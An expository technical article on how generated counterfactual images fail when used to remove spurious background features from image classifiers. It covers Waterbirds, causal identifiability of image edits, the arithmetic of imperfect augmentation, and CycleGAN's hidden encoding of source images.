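# How generated counterfactual images fail when they are used to remove spurious features

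## What a counterfactual image should do, and four ways it can fail

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels on a set of example pictures, but doesn't specify which part of a picture the network should use. If cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does, and the network may come to rely on the grass. One remedy is to generate the missing pictures, such as cows on sand. An image generator replaces the grass in a cow photograph with sand, and the network trains on both versions with the same label. The new picture is a *counterfactual image*, a generated version of an image in which one chosen factor differs and the rest should stay the same. How well this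 remedy works depends on the edits, which can go wrong in four main ways.

### Birds on the wrong background

A standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The *class* is the label the classifier must predict, either "waterbird" for gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar birds, or "landbird" for the rest. The bird itself, including its bill, feet and plumage, is the *class-relevant content* because it makes the label correct. The background is a *spurious feature* because it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and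 Goldenberg (2021) tell the two apart by intervening on a feature and asking whether the label would change. For example, moving a warbler from a forest background to an ocean one does not change its label, because it is still a landbird.

Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of each class on its usual background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the resulting training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Each combination of class and background is a group, and the two rare combinations (240 images in all) are the *minority groups*. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every minority image.

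Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The water rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that the worst group is usually, but not necessarily, the minority group. They can differ because the worst group depends on the classifier, while the minority group depends on the data.

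Why would a network settle for the background? Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point to the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images, and the spurious feature does not enter that objective at all. When class and background nearly always agree, the network favours whichever is easier to learn, and a wash of blue is easier than the shape of a bill. Researchers call a feature that a classifier uses in this way a *shortcut*. (In Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the word means the decision rule itself, one that does well on benchmarks and fails in harder conditions.)

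The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account, except that their network, a ResNet50, also learned the few minority images in the training set, presumably by memorizing them one by one. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images of every group. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% on the worst group. When the researchers prevented memorization by stopping training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy on new images fell to 6.7%, close to what the pure water rule would score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern on other datasets, with the heaviest reliance on the spurious feature when that feature is very simple, such as the brightness of a background.

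Large models trained on web images still have this problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text, on Waterbirds without further training. Both scored about 51% on the worst group. The newer Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% when Roder and Schweighofer prompted it to ignore the background. Models can also report absent objects because the surroundings suggest them. The vision-language model in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this in 56 to 65% of test images that showed only suggestive surroundings.

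Changing the background can repair a classifier. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all the minority images, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. They raised this to 92.2% by cutting out every bird with a learned mask, filling the hole, and pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. This is about as favourable a case as one could design, because the Waterbirds test images were also made by cutting and pasting, and pasting never redraws the bird. A generator that repaints a whole photograph can make many more errors.

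### Four requirements and four failures

Each image must meet two requirements, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) described for their face-editing program *AttGAN* as "change what you want" and "only change what you want". The *target factor*, the thing the edit is meant to change, must change, and the class-relevant content must stay. If the target factor is the background in a photograph of a gull on a lake, the lake must go and the gull must remain a gull. Changes that follow from the new background are also legitimate. For example, a warbler moved from a forest to a lake should catch more light and cast a reflection. Any change beyond the target factor and its causal effects is a *side effect*.

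A *failed edit* leaves the target factor in place, or leaves enough of it to detect. For example, an edited image might show a gull among bamboo with a strip of lake still visible between its legs. The classifier can still use the water, and the image does some harm because it adds another waterbird with water to a set that already had too many. Even a trace that no person would notice may be enough for a network.

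The opposite failure is an edit that alters what defines the class. Suppose an edit removes the lake but also removes the gull's webbed feet and makes its bill short and conical. Little in the picture then supports the label "waterbird". In *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024) used a popular image generator, Stable Inpainting 2.0, to add new backgrounds to a cut-out swan. The generator blended the swan into a rock in one picture and into a bed in another. The researchers call this "object expansion" and attribute it to such models being trained to fill gaps in pictures rather than to set an object in a scene.

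In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, losing part of the bird did more harm than keeping some of the background. They trained their cutting tool on two kinds of bad mask. Masks that trimmed the edges of the bird lowered worst-group accuracy sharply, while masks that kept a rim of old background around it lowered accuracy only slightly. These results come from one method on one dataset, though, and a thin rim is a mild kind of failed edit.

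The other two requirements apply to the training set as a whole. The correlation between class and background must weaken, and nothing else about the generated images may predict the label.

In the original Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water backgrounds show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with land backgrounds. Suppose we edit each image once to move the bird to the opposite background, then add the edited images to the originals. If every edit succeeds, the share of waterbirds is 23% on both backgrounds, and the background no longer helps predict the label. If a random half of the edits leave the old background in place, the shares are 44% on water and 10% on land, so the background is a much weaker cue than before but still a usable one.

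An edit can also miss this requirement by reproducing the correlation it was supposed to break, since the generator usually learned from the same kind of photographs as the classifier. Imagine an edited image of an intact warbler over water, where the water is a dark forest pond edged with trees because that is the only water that appeared behind warblers in the generator's training data. The real gulls are on open sea. Each picture looks fine on its own, but a classifier can still separate the classes by telling pond from sea. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, describe how standard training makes a generator memorize spurious correlations and then distort images of combinations that were rare in its data. If a combination never occurs in the data, the generator may be unable to produce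 it. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, give the example of handwritten digits in which every zero is red; a standard generator trained on them cannot make a green zero.

A counterfactual image can also fail because of *generator artifacts*, the traces, visible or not, that a generator leaves in images it makes or alters. Suppose an engineer notices that the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and generates a thousand more but no other images. Each shows a realistic gull in a forest, except for a faint blurred seam around the bird's outline. Because only waterbirds have the seam, the classifier can use it as a shortcut in place of the background.

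Editing both classes does not necessarily remove this danger. In the doubled dataset above, the background alone is useless, but the edited images are mostly landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A rule that predicts from the background, and reverses its answer when it detects the generator's trace, is right on 95% of the images. On unedited photographs, this rule is the same as the old water rule. Training on this data would favor such a rule, but whether real networks learn it is a question for experiment. Roder and Schweighofer's procedure avoids this problem because every training image is a composite and both classes get their backgrounds from the same random draw. Chang and colleagues had a related problem when they erased objects from images. The outline of the filled hole still revealed what had been there, so they erased rectangles instead.

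One bad image can show two failures at once. If a generator's training data included very few landbirds at sea, a request to show this warbler over the open ocean may produce a gull. The edit has then changed the class-relevant content, and in the direction of the training correlation. The same happened in face editing. He et al. describe an earlier method in which adding blond hair always turned a man into a woman, because most of the blond people in the training photographs were women. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still lists changing hair color and gender together among the faults of fast editing methods, along with changes too weak to see clearly.

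The harm the gull image does depends on its label. If it keeps the label "landbird", the classifier learns that gull shapes can be landbirds. If someone corrects the label, the training set gains another waterbird on water. A person who inspects only the picture will record that the bird was altered but miss the cause, which is in what the generator learned and which a stronger edit would not fix.

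### How generators make an edit

*Translation networks* learn to turn one kind of image into another from two unpaired sets of examples, such as birds on land and birds on water. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, the model for this type. One generator, G, maps land images to water images, and another, F, maps them back. For each set, a discriminator network learns to distinguish real images from translated ones, and the generators learn to fool it. That alone would let G turn any land image into any water image, so CycleGAN adds a cycle loss, which penalizes the difference between a land image x and F(G(x)), and likewise in the other direction. Neither the discriminators nor the cycle loss specifically protects the bird. The discriminators compare whole sets, and in Waterbirds 98% of the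 land images show landbirds while 85% of the water images show waterbirds, so translations that matched the water set perfectly would have to turn most landbirds into waterbirds. The cycle loss only requires that F can recover the original image from the translated one.

*Conditional generators with attribute inputs* take an image and a list of the properties that the result should have. In AttGAN, an encoder compresses the face into a code, and a decoder rebuilds a face from the code and the list. No photograph exists of the same face with the other attributes, so training uses indirect checks. An attribute classifier checks that the edited face has the new properties, a reconstruction loss checks that the decoder returns the original face when given the original list, and a discriminator checks realism. But the attribute classifier learns from the same correlated photographs, so it could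 itself use a gull as evidence of water. Sauer and Geiger instead design a generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background, arranged as a structural causal model (a set of equations that define each variable in terms of its causes and noise).

*Diffusion models* learn to remove noise from images, and can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To edit an existing picture, Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, add a chosen amount of noise, enough to hide the details but not the layout, and then use the model to remove it. In later text-driven versions, a new prompt, such as "a warbler over the sea", guides the noise removal, and a setting called classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise makes the results more realistic but less faithful to the original. If too little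 is added, the forest behind the warbler remains, while too much removes the warbler as well. A prompt also cannot specify which features cause which, so the model relies on the correlations in its training data, as *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) points out.

Many diffusion editors therefore use an *edit mask*, which marks the region they may change, and a *keep mask*, which marks the region they must preserve. The user draws the mask or, as *SAM-Flow* (2026) describes, the program estimates it, for instance by comparing what the model would do under the old and new prompts. A mask around the bird can protect the bird's pixels, but, as the swan shows, it does not stop the model from painting more bird outside them.

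### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof that two different worlds would produce the same biased photographs but different counterfactual images applies to every generator trained only on those photographs, whatever its size. It shows that the photographs cannot determine which counterfactual images are correct, but not how often generators fail in practice.

Experimenters plant a correlation so that they can check every answer. Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure themselves and know which bird went onto which background. Datasets made this way are artificial, and they often separate objects from backgrounds more cleanly than real photographs do.

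Edited images can be evaluated by checking whether the edit removed the lake and kept the gull. Another classifier often does this check, but it may have shortcuts of its own, and an image that passes may still be of no use in training. Training experiments test that use directly by training a model on the edited images and measuring its worst-group accuracy on real ones. But it is impossible to tell from one accuracy figure which of the four failures lowered it.

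The medical case studies show which failures occur in data that was not designed for studying them. These studies are also the hardest to check, because no one can take the X-ray a patient would have had without the disease.

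## Theory: what a generator can learn from biased data

A generator trained on Waterbirds could match the distribution of the photographs perfectly and still change the bird when someone uses it to replace the background. Learning which images occur is a different task from learning how an image would differ if one thing in it changed, and causal models formalize the difference.

### A causal model of a photograph

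A structural causal model for bird photographs might start with the place L that the photographer visits, coast or inland. L influences both the bird type B and the background G. The image is X = g(B, G, E), where the noise E covers everything else that affects the picture, such as pose, light and distance. L is a *confounder* because it causes both B and G, which makes them correlated even though neither causes the other.

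An *intervention*, written do(G = land), replaces the equation for the background with the constant "land" and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from selecting photographs that already have land backgrounds. If the two classes are equally common and 95% of each class appears on its usual background, then 95% of the photographs with land backgrounds show landbirds. After the intervention, half of all photographs show landbirds, because putting land behind every bird does not change how common each class is.

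A counterfactual concerns one particular photograph. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, set out the standard procedure, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in three steps. *Abduction* infers the noise from the image (this gull has its wings half open, and the sun is low on the left). *Action* sets the background to land. *Prediction* runs the image equation again with the old noise and the new background. When the image determines the noise exactly, the steps fit on one line:

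x* = g(b, land, g⁻¹(b, water, x))

Here x is the original photograph, b is its bird, and g⁻¹ recovers the noise. Nobody knows the true g for photographs, so an editing model has to learn a substitute. In AttGAN, for instance, the encoder roughly performs abduction and the decoder roughly performs prediction.

### Measuring the bias, and choosing what to change

*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal model in which a class factor Z₀ and other factors Z₁ to Zₙ produce the image. Confounders link the factors, but no factor causes another. If the place links the bird to the background, for example, the bias follows what causal theory calls a back-door path, from the bird back to the place, forward to the background, and through the image to the classifier's answer.

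To measure how much confounding there is, they compare observing with intervening. Two factors are unconfounded when p(Zᵢ | Zⱼ) equals p(Zᵢ | do(Zⱼ)). The *directed information* is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

I(Zᵢ → Zⱼ) = E[ log p(Zᵢ | Zⱼ) / p(Zᵢ | do(Zⱼ)) ]

In general this quantity depends on the direction, so Reddy and colleagues define the confounding between two factors as the sum of its values in both directions. Because no factor causes another, forcing a value on Zⱼ has no effect on Zᵢ, so p(Zᵢ | do(Zⱼ)) equals p(Zᵢ). Each ratio then becomes p(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) / (p(Zᵢ)p(Zⱼ)), whose average logarithm is the mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The confounding is therefore twice the mutual information between the two factors.

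Anyone with labels for bird and background can compute the confounding by counting how often each combination occurs. If the classes are equally common and bird and background agree in 95% of images, the mutual information is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, and the confounding is 1.43 bits. However, the confounding equals twice the mutual information only under the assumed causal graph. If a swimming duck makes ripples, the bird causes part of its background, and some of the mutual information reflects that effect rather than bias.

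The same framework sorts augmentation methods by the variable they set.

| Variable set | What happens to a gull on a lake | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Class factor | A landbird replaces the gull, the lake stays, and the label changes | Conditional generators |
| Spurious factor | Land replaces the lake, and the gull and its label stay | CycleGAN |
| Both | The program draws a new bird and a new background independently | Counterfactual Generative Networks |
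| The image itself | Patches of other photographs cover parts of the picture, or filters distort it | CutMix, AugMix |

Reddy and colleagues prove that setting the bird, the background or both reduces their measure of confounding to zero, because the confounder no longer controls both factors. Manipulating the finished image does not have this effect. A patch cut from a gull photograph includes some of the lake behind the gull, and pasting it over another picture also weakens the link between that picture and its true bird. Reddy and colleagues prefer to set only the class factor, here the bird, because that takes one intervention however many spurious factors there are.

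The proof covers images drawn from the altered model, but in practice engineers add such images to the biased originals. Suppose each original gets one copy with a random background. Class and background agree in 95% of the originals and 50% of the copies, so they agree in 72.5% of the combined set and still have 0.15 bits of mutual information. To reduce that to zero, engineers would have to discard the originals or overcorrect by giving each copy the opposite background from its original.

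The proof also assumes a generator that can carry out the intervention. Reddy and colleagues observe that conditional generators need unconfounded data to learn this, and they trained theirs on the part of the training set that lacked the spurious correlation, with accuracies that varied widely between generators. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) had earlier noted in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that counterfactuals become harder to generate as confounding grows. The remedy is therefore hardest to build for heavily confounded datasets, which need it most.

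### Two generators that fit the same photographs

In the extreme case, every waterbird in the dataset is on water and every landbird is on land. Two hypothetical generators each have two binary inputs, named "bird" and "background". In the faithful generator, each input controls the feature it is named after. In the crossed generator, each input controls the other's feature, so changing "background" changes the bird.

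During training, both switches always point the same way. With both at "water", each generator draws a gull on a lake, and with both at "land", each draws a warbler in a forest. Any score that compares their output with the training photographs is therefore the same for both generators. Suppose we start from the gull on the lake and change only the "background" switch to "land". The faithful generator draws a gull in a forest. The crossed generator draws a warbler on a lake, which leaves the target factor (the background) unchanged and removes the class-relevant content (the gull). This picture still enters the training set under the label "waterbird".

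Labeling the backgrounds doesn't help, because the background labels would be identical to the class labels. Network design or training details may favor one generator over the other, but that preference is not based on evidence from the photographs.

A counterfactual is *identifiable* if every causal model that fits the available information yields the same result for it. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that labeled images alone almost never identify an image counterfactual. They also show that the distribution of edited images is still not identifiable after adding a causal diagram, which records which variables cause which and where hidden confounders lie.

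The running example is an edit that changes the age of a face. In the example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have gray hair. If the edit ages a young man who has no gray hair, how likely should he be to have gray hair in the edited picture?

- If hair color at each age is a fresh draw, the answer is 40%.
- If people who are gray when young stay gray, and age only adds to them, it is 25%.
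- If age has no effect on hair, and a hidden common cause explains the difference between the groups, it is 0%.

All of these models produce the same photographs. A diagram with an arrow from age to hair, and no hidden common cause of the two, rules out the model in which 0% of young people without gray hair would turn gray with age, but not the other two. Among 100 young people, 20 are gray and 80 are not, and 40 of the 100 should be gray in old age. If all of the original 20 stay gray, 20 of the other 80 must turn gray, which is 25%. If none of the original 20 stays gray, 40 of the 80 must turn gray, which is 50%. The photographs and the diagram together narrow this share only to between 25% and 50%.

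Unlabeled features add a further ambiguity. Suppose half the faces at every age are smiling. A generator that reverses the smile whenever it changes the age fits the photographs as well as one that leaves the smile alone. Similarly, a bird generator could turn gulls into pelicans whenever it changed the background, provided the mix of species was the same on both backgrounds. This would not harm a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, but it would give a species classifier images with the wrong labels.

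### What a causally consistent estimator guarantees

Since the exact answer can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim accept any answer that the data and the diagram allow. The user lists the features that matter, called the "care set". An estimator is *counterfactually consistent* for that set if it reproduces the distribution of the labeled images and its answers about the listed features fall within the allowed interval. They prove that any model that obeys the correct diagram and matches the data has this property. For gray hair, any answer between 25% and 50% is acceptable. The definition doesn't restrict counterfactual answers about features outside the care set.

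If the edited feature does not cause another feature, the interval for that other feature shrinks to a single value. Age does not cause gender, so an edit to age must leave gender unchanged with probability 1, however strongly the two are correlated in the photographs. A training set of bird images needs this same guarantee, and it holds if the causal diagram has no arrow from background to bird, because an edit to the background must then leave the bird unchanged.

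One experiment used images of colored digits, some with a bar across the top. The digit influenced whether the bar appeared but was only correlated with the color. Changing a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore keep the red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. A standard conditional generator tended to change the color too. Sauer and Geiger's network kept both the color and the bar. The consistent estimator removed the bar at a rate within this range in all four runs.

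The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the diagram, the fit and the labels for the care set. It also requires photographs of the combination that the user requests. In the dataset without exceptions, the crossed generator matches the correct diagram and fits every photograph, but it still changes the bird.

The same researchers' later paper, *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2025), shows that the probability of an edited image is the product of three terms, which correspond closely to the failures. Two match AttGAN's rules, to change the target factor and to leave alone whatever it does not cause. The third requires the things it does cause to change by the right amount. In the paper's example, a picture of a woman in a garden is edited to change the weather from sun to rain. Her age and pose should stay the same, and an umbrella should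 probably appear. An editor that follows correlations may change her age, because young women appear more often in the rainy training pictures. An editor built to preserve everything but the weather never adds the umbrella.

### What exceptions, outside data and masks add

In principle, a few exceptions are enough to distinguish the two bird generators. The crossed generator would draw the wrong picture for every minority image in Waterbirds, so with unlimited data of this kind, the faithful generator would always fit better. But a network with enough capacity could memorize the few waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues' classifier apparently did, and remain crossed for every other gull.

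Exceptions show what a gull in a forest looks like, but not what else should change when one factor does. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) examines that question using images of zeros and ones on green or blue backgrounds, where a hidden variable influences both digit and color. It uses bounds published by the economist Charles Manski in 1990, which give the range of effects an intervention could have when only observational data are available. For the bird example, if waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each appear on the matching background, the bounds place the probability of a water background after do(bird = waterbird) between 47.5% and 97.5%. That range includes both 50%, the right answer if the bird has no effect on the background, and 95%, the right answer if the correlation comes entirely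 from the bird's effect on the background.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, three conventional generators (a variational autoencoder, a diffusion model and an adversarial network) all kept the bias of their training data. Pan and Bareinboim's estimator came closer to the truth, but its runs from different random starting points clustered near a single value, although the bounds allowed a much wider range. Getting similar answers from repeated retraining is therefore little evidence that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues propose training a family of models that fit the data about equally well but differ in their assumed confounder, which makes the spread visible, though they do not promise that the family covers every possibility.

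Outside data can supply the missing combinations. Web images probably include gulls on lawns and in parking lots, so a generator trained on them has some basis for separating bird from background. But it also learns the correlations in those images, as the rainy garden illustrates. To control these correlations, Pan and Bareinboim require labels for a set of variables that blocks the back-door paths, and add a condition that changing the edited factor must not change anything it does not cause. Under those conditions, they prove that even unlabeled features stay the same. The proof relies heavily on the added condition, which has to come from outside the photographs.

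Other records about the same cases can also help estimate counterfactuals. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies medical notes, where a model can use a caregiver's writing style as a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis. The method uses medications and laboratory results to estimate what another caregiver would have written about a patient. It assumes that, among patients with the same records, which caregiver a patient sees is unrelated to the notes each caregiver would have written. If caregivers see patients who differ in ways the records don't capture, the generated notes may retain the bias.

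If a generator alters the bird when it edits the background, the most direct remedy is a mask that keeps the bird's pixels fixed. However, the mask also prevents changes that should happen, such as new light on the feathers.

### Assumptions that single out one answer

Some recent theory recovers a unique counterfactual by making stronger assumptions about how images arise. In the gray-hair example, one such assumption is that aging preserves rank, meaning that people who are more inclined to gray hair when young are also more inclined to it when old. Everyone who is gray when young would then also be gray when old, and the interval from 25% to 50% would narrow to the single value 25%.

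For a single continuous quantity such as brightness, rank preservation means that the brightest picture on water becomes the brightest on land. But an image has many thousands of dimensions and no obvious ranking. Even an invertible generator, in which each image corresponds to one setting of the noise, can make the wrong edits. Suppose the noise is a round cloud of points, with pose on one axis and light on the other. A generator could rotate the cloud by 90 degrees whenever the background is land. The rotated cloud looks the same, so the photographs would have the same statistics, but each edit from water to land would swap pose and light.

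De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues exclude such turns with *optimal transport*, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Under regularity conditions, there is exactly one optimal map from noise to images, and it extends rank preservation to many dimensions. If the true image equation has this form and the noise is independent of the labeled causes, the photographs are enough to identify the counterfactual. They also prove similar results under hidden confounding by using further variables, such as one that accounts for the confounding.

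Bird photographs could easily violate these conditions. If coastal light is brighter than inland light, the place affects the noise as well as the background, which violates independence. The map also needs a target distribution, and a dataset with no gulls on land doesn't provide one. The photographs cannot show that the real image equation preserves rank, because models that don't preserve rank fit them equally well.

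The theory holds up in a test with known answers, where the task was to predict where points on ellipses would lie at a different angle. The transport version had an average error of less than 1%, compared with 607% for an earlier invertible model. The true answers are not known for real images, so researchers usually score whether an edit that changes nothing returns the original, whether the requested attribute appears, and whether reversing the edit restores the picture. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that good scores on all of these do not establish identification. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adds causal controls to a text-to-image diffusion model, reports strong reversibility but still calls exact identifiability an open challenge. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) moves the image directly from one condition to the other without recovering the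 noise. This removes a source of error in the abduction step, but does not by itself establish which of several equally well-fitting causal models is true.

### What imperfect edits do to a training set

The harm done by a generator that sometimes fails can be partly calculated. The figures below come from arithmetic, not from a published experiment. Suppose that, as in the doubled Waterbirds set, class and background agree in 95% of the original images, and each image gets one edited copy meant to have the opposite background and the same label. Suppose also that a share q of the edits succeeds in every group, that a failed edit leaves the old background unchanged, and that editing leaves no other trace in the image.

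Class and background then agree in a fraction 0.95 − 0.9q of the copies. Averaging with the originals gives 0.95 − 0.45q for the whole set. For the last column, we also assume that the classes are equally common.

| Edits that succeed (q) | Images in which class and background agree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 63.5% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 0.006 |
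| 100% | 50% | 0 |

An editor that succeeds on only 70% of images (q = 70%) still removes over nine tenths of the mutual information between the label and the spurious feature. More copies can offset the remaining bias, and with two per image, agreement between the label and the feature falls to 53%. This works only if more than half of the edits succeed, because otherwise the copies still favor the old pairing.

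Edits that destroy the class add wrong labels mostly to the minority groups, which the edits are meant to help. If every edit changes the background but one in ten also ruins the bird, then for every 100 originals, the minority groups contain 5 originals and 95 edited copies, of which 9.5 are mislabeled on average. The majority groups contain 95 originals and 5 copies, of which 0.5 are mislabeled. The error rate is therefore 9.5% in the minority groups and 0.5% in the majority groups. Making more copies of each original pushes the minority rate toward 10%.

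What a classifier learns from these images depends on how the generator failed to preserve the bird. If the generator smeared the bird beyond recognition, the background is the only cue left, and in 95% of such images it is the opposite of the label's usual background. If the generator turned landbirds at sea into gulls, and waterbirds in forests into warblers, the mislabeled images look like majority images. With classes of equal size, 8.7% of the images that show a waterbird on water would then be labeled "landbird".

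Feder and colleagues give a bound that covers both kinds of error. It limits a classifier's error on data in which class and spurious attribute are independent. That error is at most the sum of the error on the augmented training set, a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow, the average distance between the generated counterfactuals and the true ones, and a remainder that vanishes when the counterfactuals are accurate. In the bird example, half the images already have any given background, and at q = 70% the edit fails on 30% of the other half. The average distance is then 0.15, which raises the bound by 15 percentage points, though the actual increase in error may be far smaller.

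The natural alternative to generating counterfactual images is *reweighting*, which counts rare combinations of class and spurious feature more heavily in training. If the classes are equal in size and the spurious feature matches the class in 95% of images, each minority image gets 19 times the weight of a majority image. With unlimited data, this leads to the right classifier, but with limited data the sampling error is large because the result depends heavily on a few minority images. Imperfect edits reduce that error but introduce a bias that more data will not remove.

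To see which matters more, Feder and colleagues ran a simulation with artificial data instead of texts. Each example had 10 coordinates that depended on its class and 300 that depended on a spurious attribute with eight possible values. A perfect edit moved the 300 coordinates all the way from the old value's center to the new one's. A corrupted edit moved them only a fraction λ of the way on average. They trained simple linear classifiers on 600 examples and varied the mutual information between class and attribute from 0 to 0.9.

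Partial edits hurt more as the correlation grew stronger, but reweighting became the better choice only when the edits were very bad. At 600 examples under strong correlation, even edits that went a fifth of the way (λ = 0.2) gave better accuracy than the methods without edits. These edits helped even though they left every edited example much closer to its old attribute than to its new one, and nearly all of them would count as failed. A deep network may tolerate partial edits less well than a linear classifier, since it can learn to treat the in-between values as a separate category. The corrupted edits also left the 10 class coordinates untouched, so the simulation does not test edits that destroy the class.

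Under a strong correlation (mutual information of about 0.74), the accuracy of classifiers trained on corrupted edits leveled off as the amount of data grew, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook the edits with λ = 0.2. The highest accuracy in that comparison was 84.9%, from edits with λ = 0.3 and 1,999 examples. A classifier given only the class coordinates reached 93.4%.

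## Controlled experiments: translation networks that hide the old image or invent new content

The corrupted edits in Feder and colleagues' simulation never changed the class, but real translation networks are not guaranteed to preserve it. CycleGAN, the best-studied of these networks, can store a copy of the old image that people cannot see, and it can add objects that the old image did not contain. Both faults result from the losses it is trained to minimize.

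### What CycleGAN's training rewards

Take CycleGAN's two generators again, G from land to water and F from water to land. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a water photograph is real. If x is a land photograph and y is a real water photograph, the adversarial loss is

E[ log D(y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(x))) ]

Training adjusts D to raise this number and G to lower it. The loss for F has the same form. The cycle loss measures the pixel differences between each original and its reconstruction:

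E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, keep CycleGAN's usual setting, which gives the cycle loss ten times the weight of the adversarial loss.

In theory, adversarial training ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can only output a probability of one half for every image (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022, *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*). On Waterbirds, as explained earlier, G could reach that point only by turning most landbirds into waterbirds.

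The cycle loss doesn't necessarily prevent this, even though it requires F to recover the warbler. F works from the exact pixel values of G(x), which can hold information a person can't see. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If G changes each number by at most one brightness level out of 256, the changes can encode about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph of the same dimensions. G can therefore lower both losses by producing a convincing picture of a gull on a lake whose pixels also encode a warbler in a forest.

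### A photograph hidden in a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed that a translation network can hide the original image in its output. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, so that one generator drew maps from photographs and the other drew photographs from maps. A vast number of photographs fit the same map, because the map doesn't show details such as the color of a roof or the position of a tree. Yet the photographs reconstructed from the generated maps were nearly identical to the originals. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed that area as solid gray, but the second generator still put the dots back in the right places.

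Chu and colleagues looked for the missing information by amplifying the local contrast of the generated maps, which revealed a fine texture in regions that had looked blank. They did the same to a real map, and the comparison showed that the texture in the generated map was an extra signal.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint for a person to notice. Saving a map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine detail rather than in the streets and parks that a person would see.

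The code was also oddly spread out. When the researchers pasted a tree onto a lawn in a photograph, the generated map changed well beyond the tree's location. Adding the changes for two different trees to the same map produced a photograph with both trees. But adding one of these changes to the map of another place didn't always produce a tree.

Chu and colleagues connect the effect to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until the second generator produced an aerial photograph of their choice, and the adjusted map looked the same as the original. They argue that CycleGAN's training is a continual attack of this kind, because the first generator learns to make maps that force the second to output a particular photograph. Unlike the target network in an ordinary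 attack, which stays fixed, the second generator also trains, and the changes needed to control it became smaller as training went on.

An edit that can be undone is therefore not necessarily a clean edit, which matters for scores based on reversibility.

### Can a classifier read the old factor?

When images are edited to remove spurious features, a picture may show only sea and still contain the forest in a form that a network can use. Chu and colleagues showed that one network, the second generator, could use such hidden information, but it had trained together with the first generator to read its code. A bird classifier would get only the edited pictures and their labels. Learning the code would help it predict the labels, since the old background still matches the label in 95% of edited Waterbirds images. However, the map experiment did not include a classifier, so it is an inference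 that one would pick up the hidden signal.

A classifier might not need to decode the old scene, because any trace of G would be enough for it to follow the rule described earlier and reverse its answer on edited pictures.

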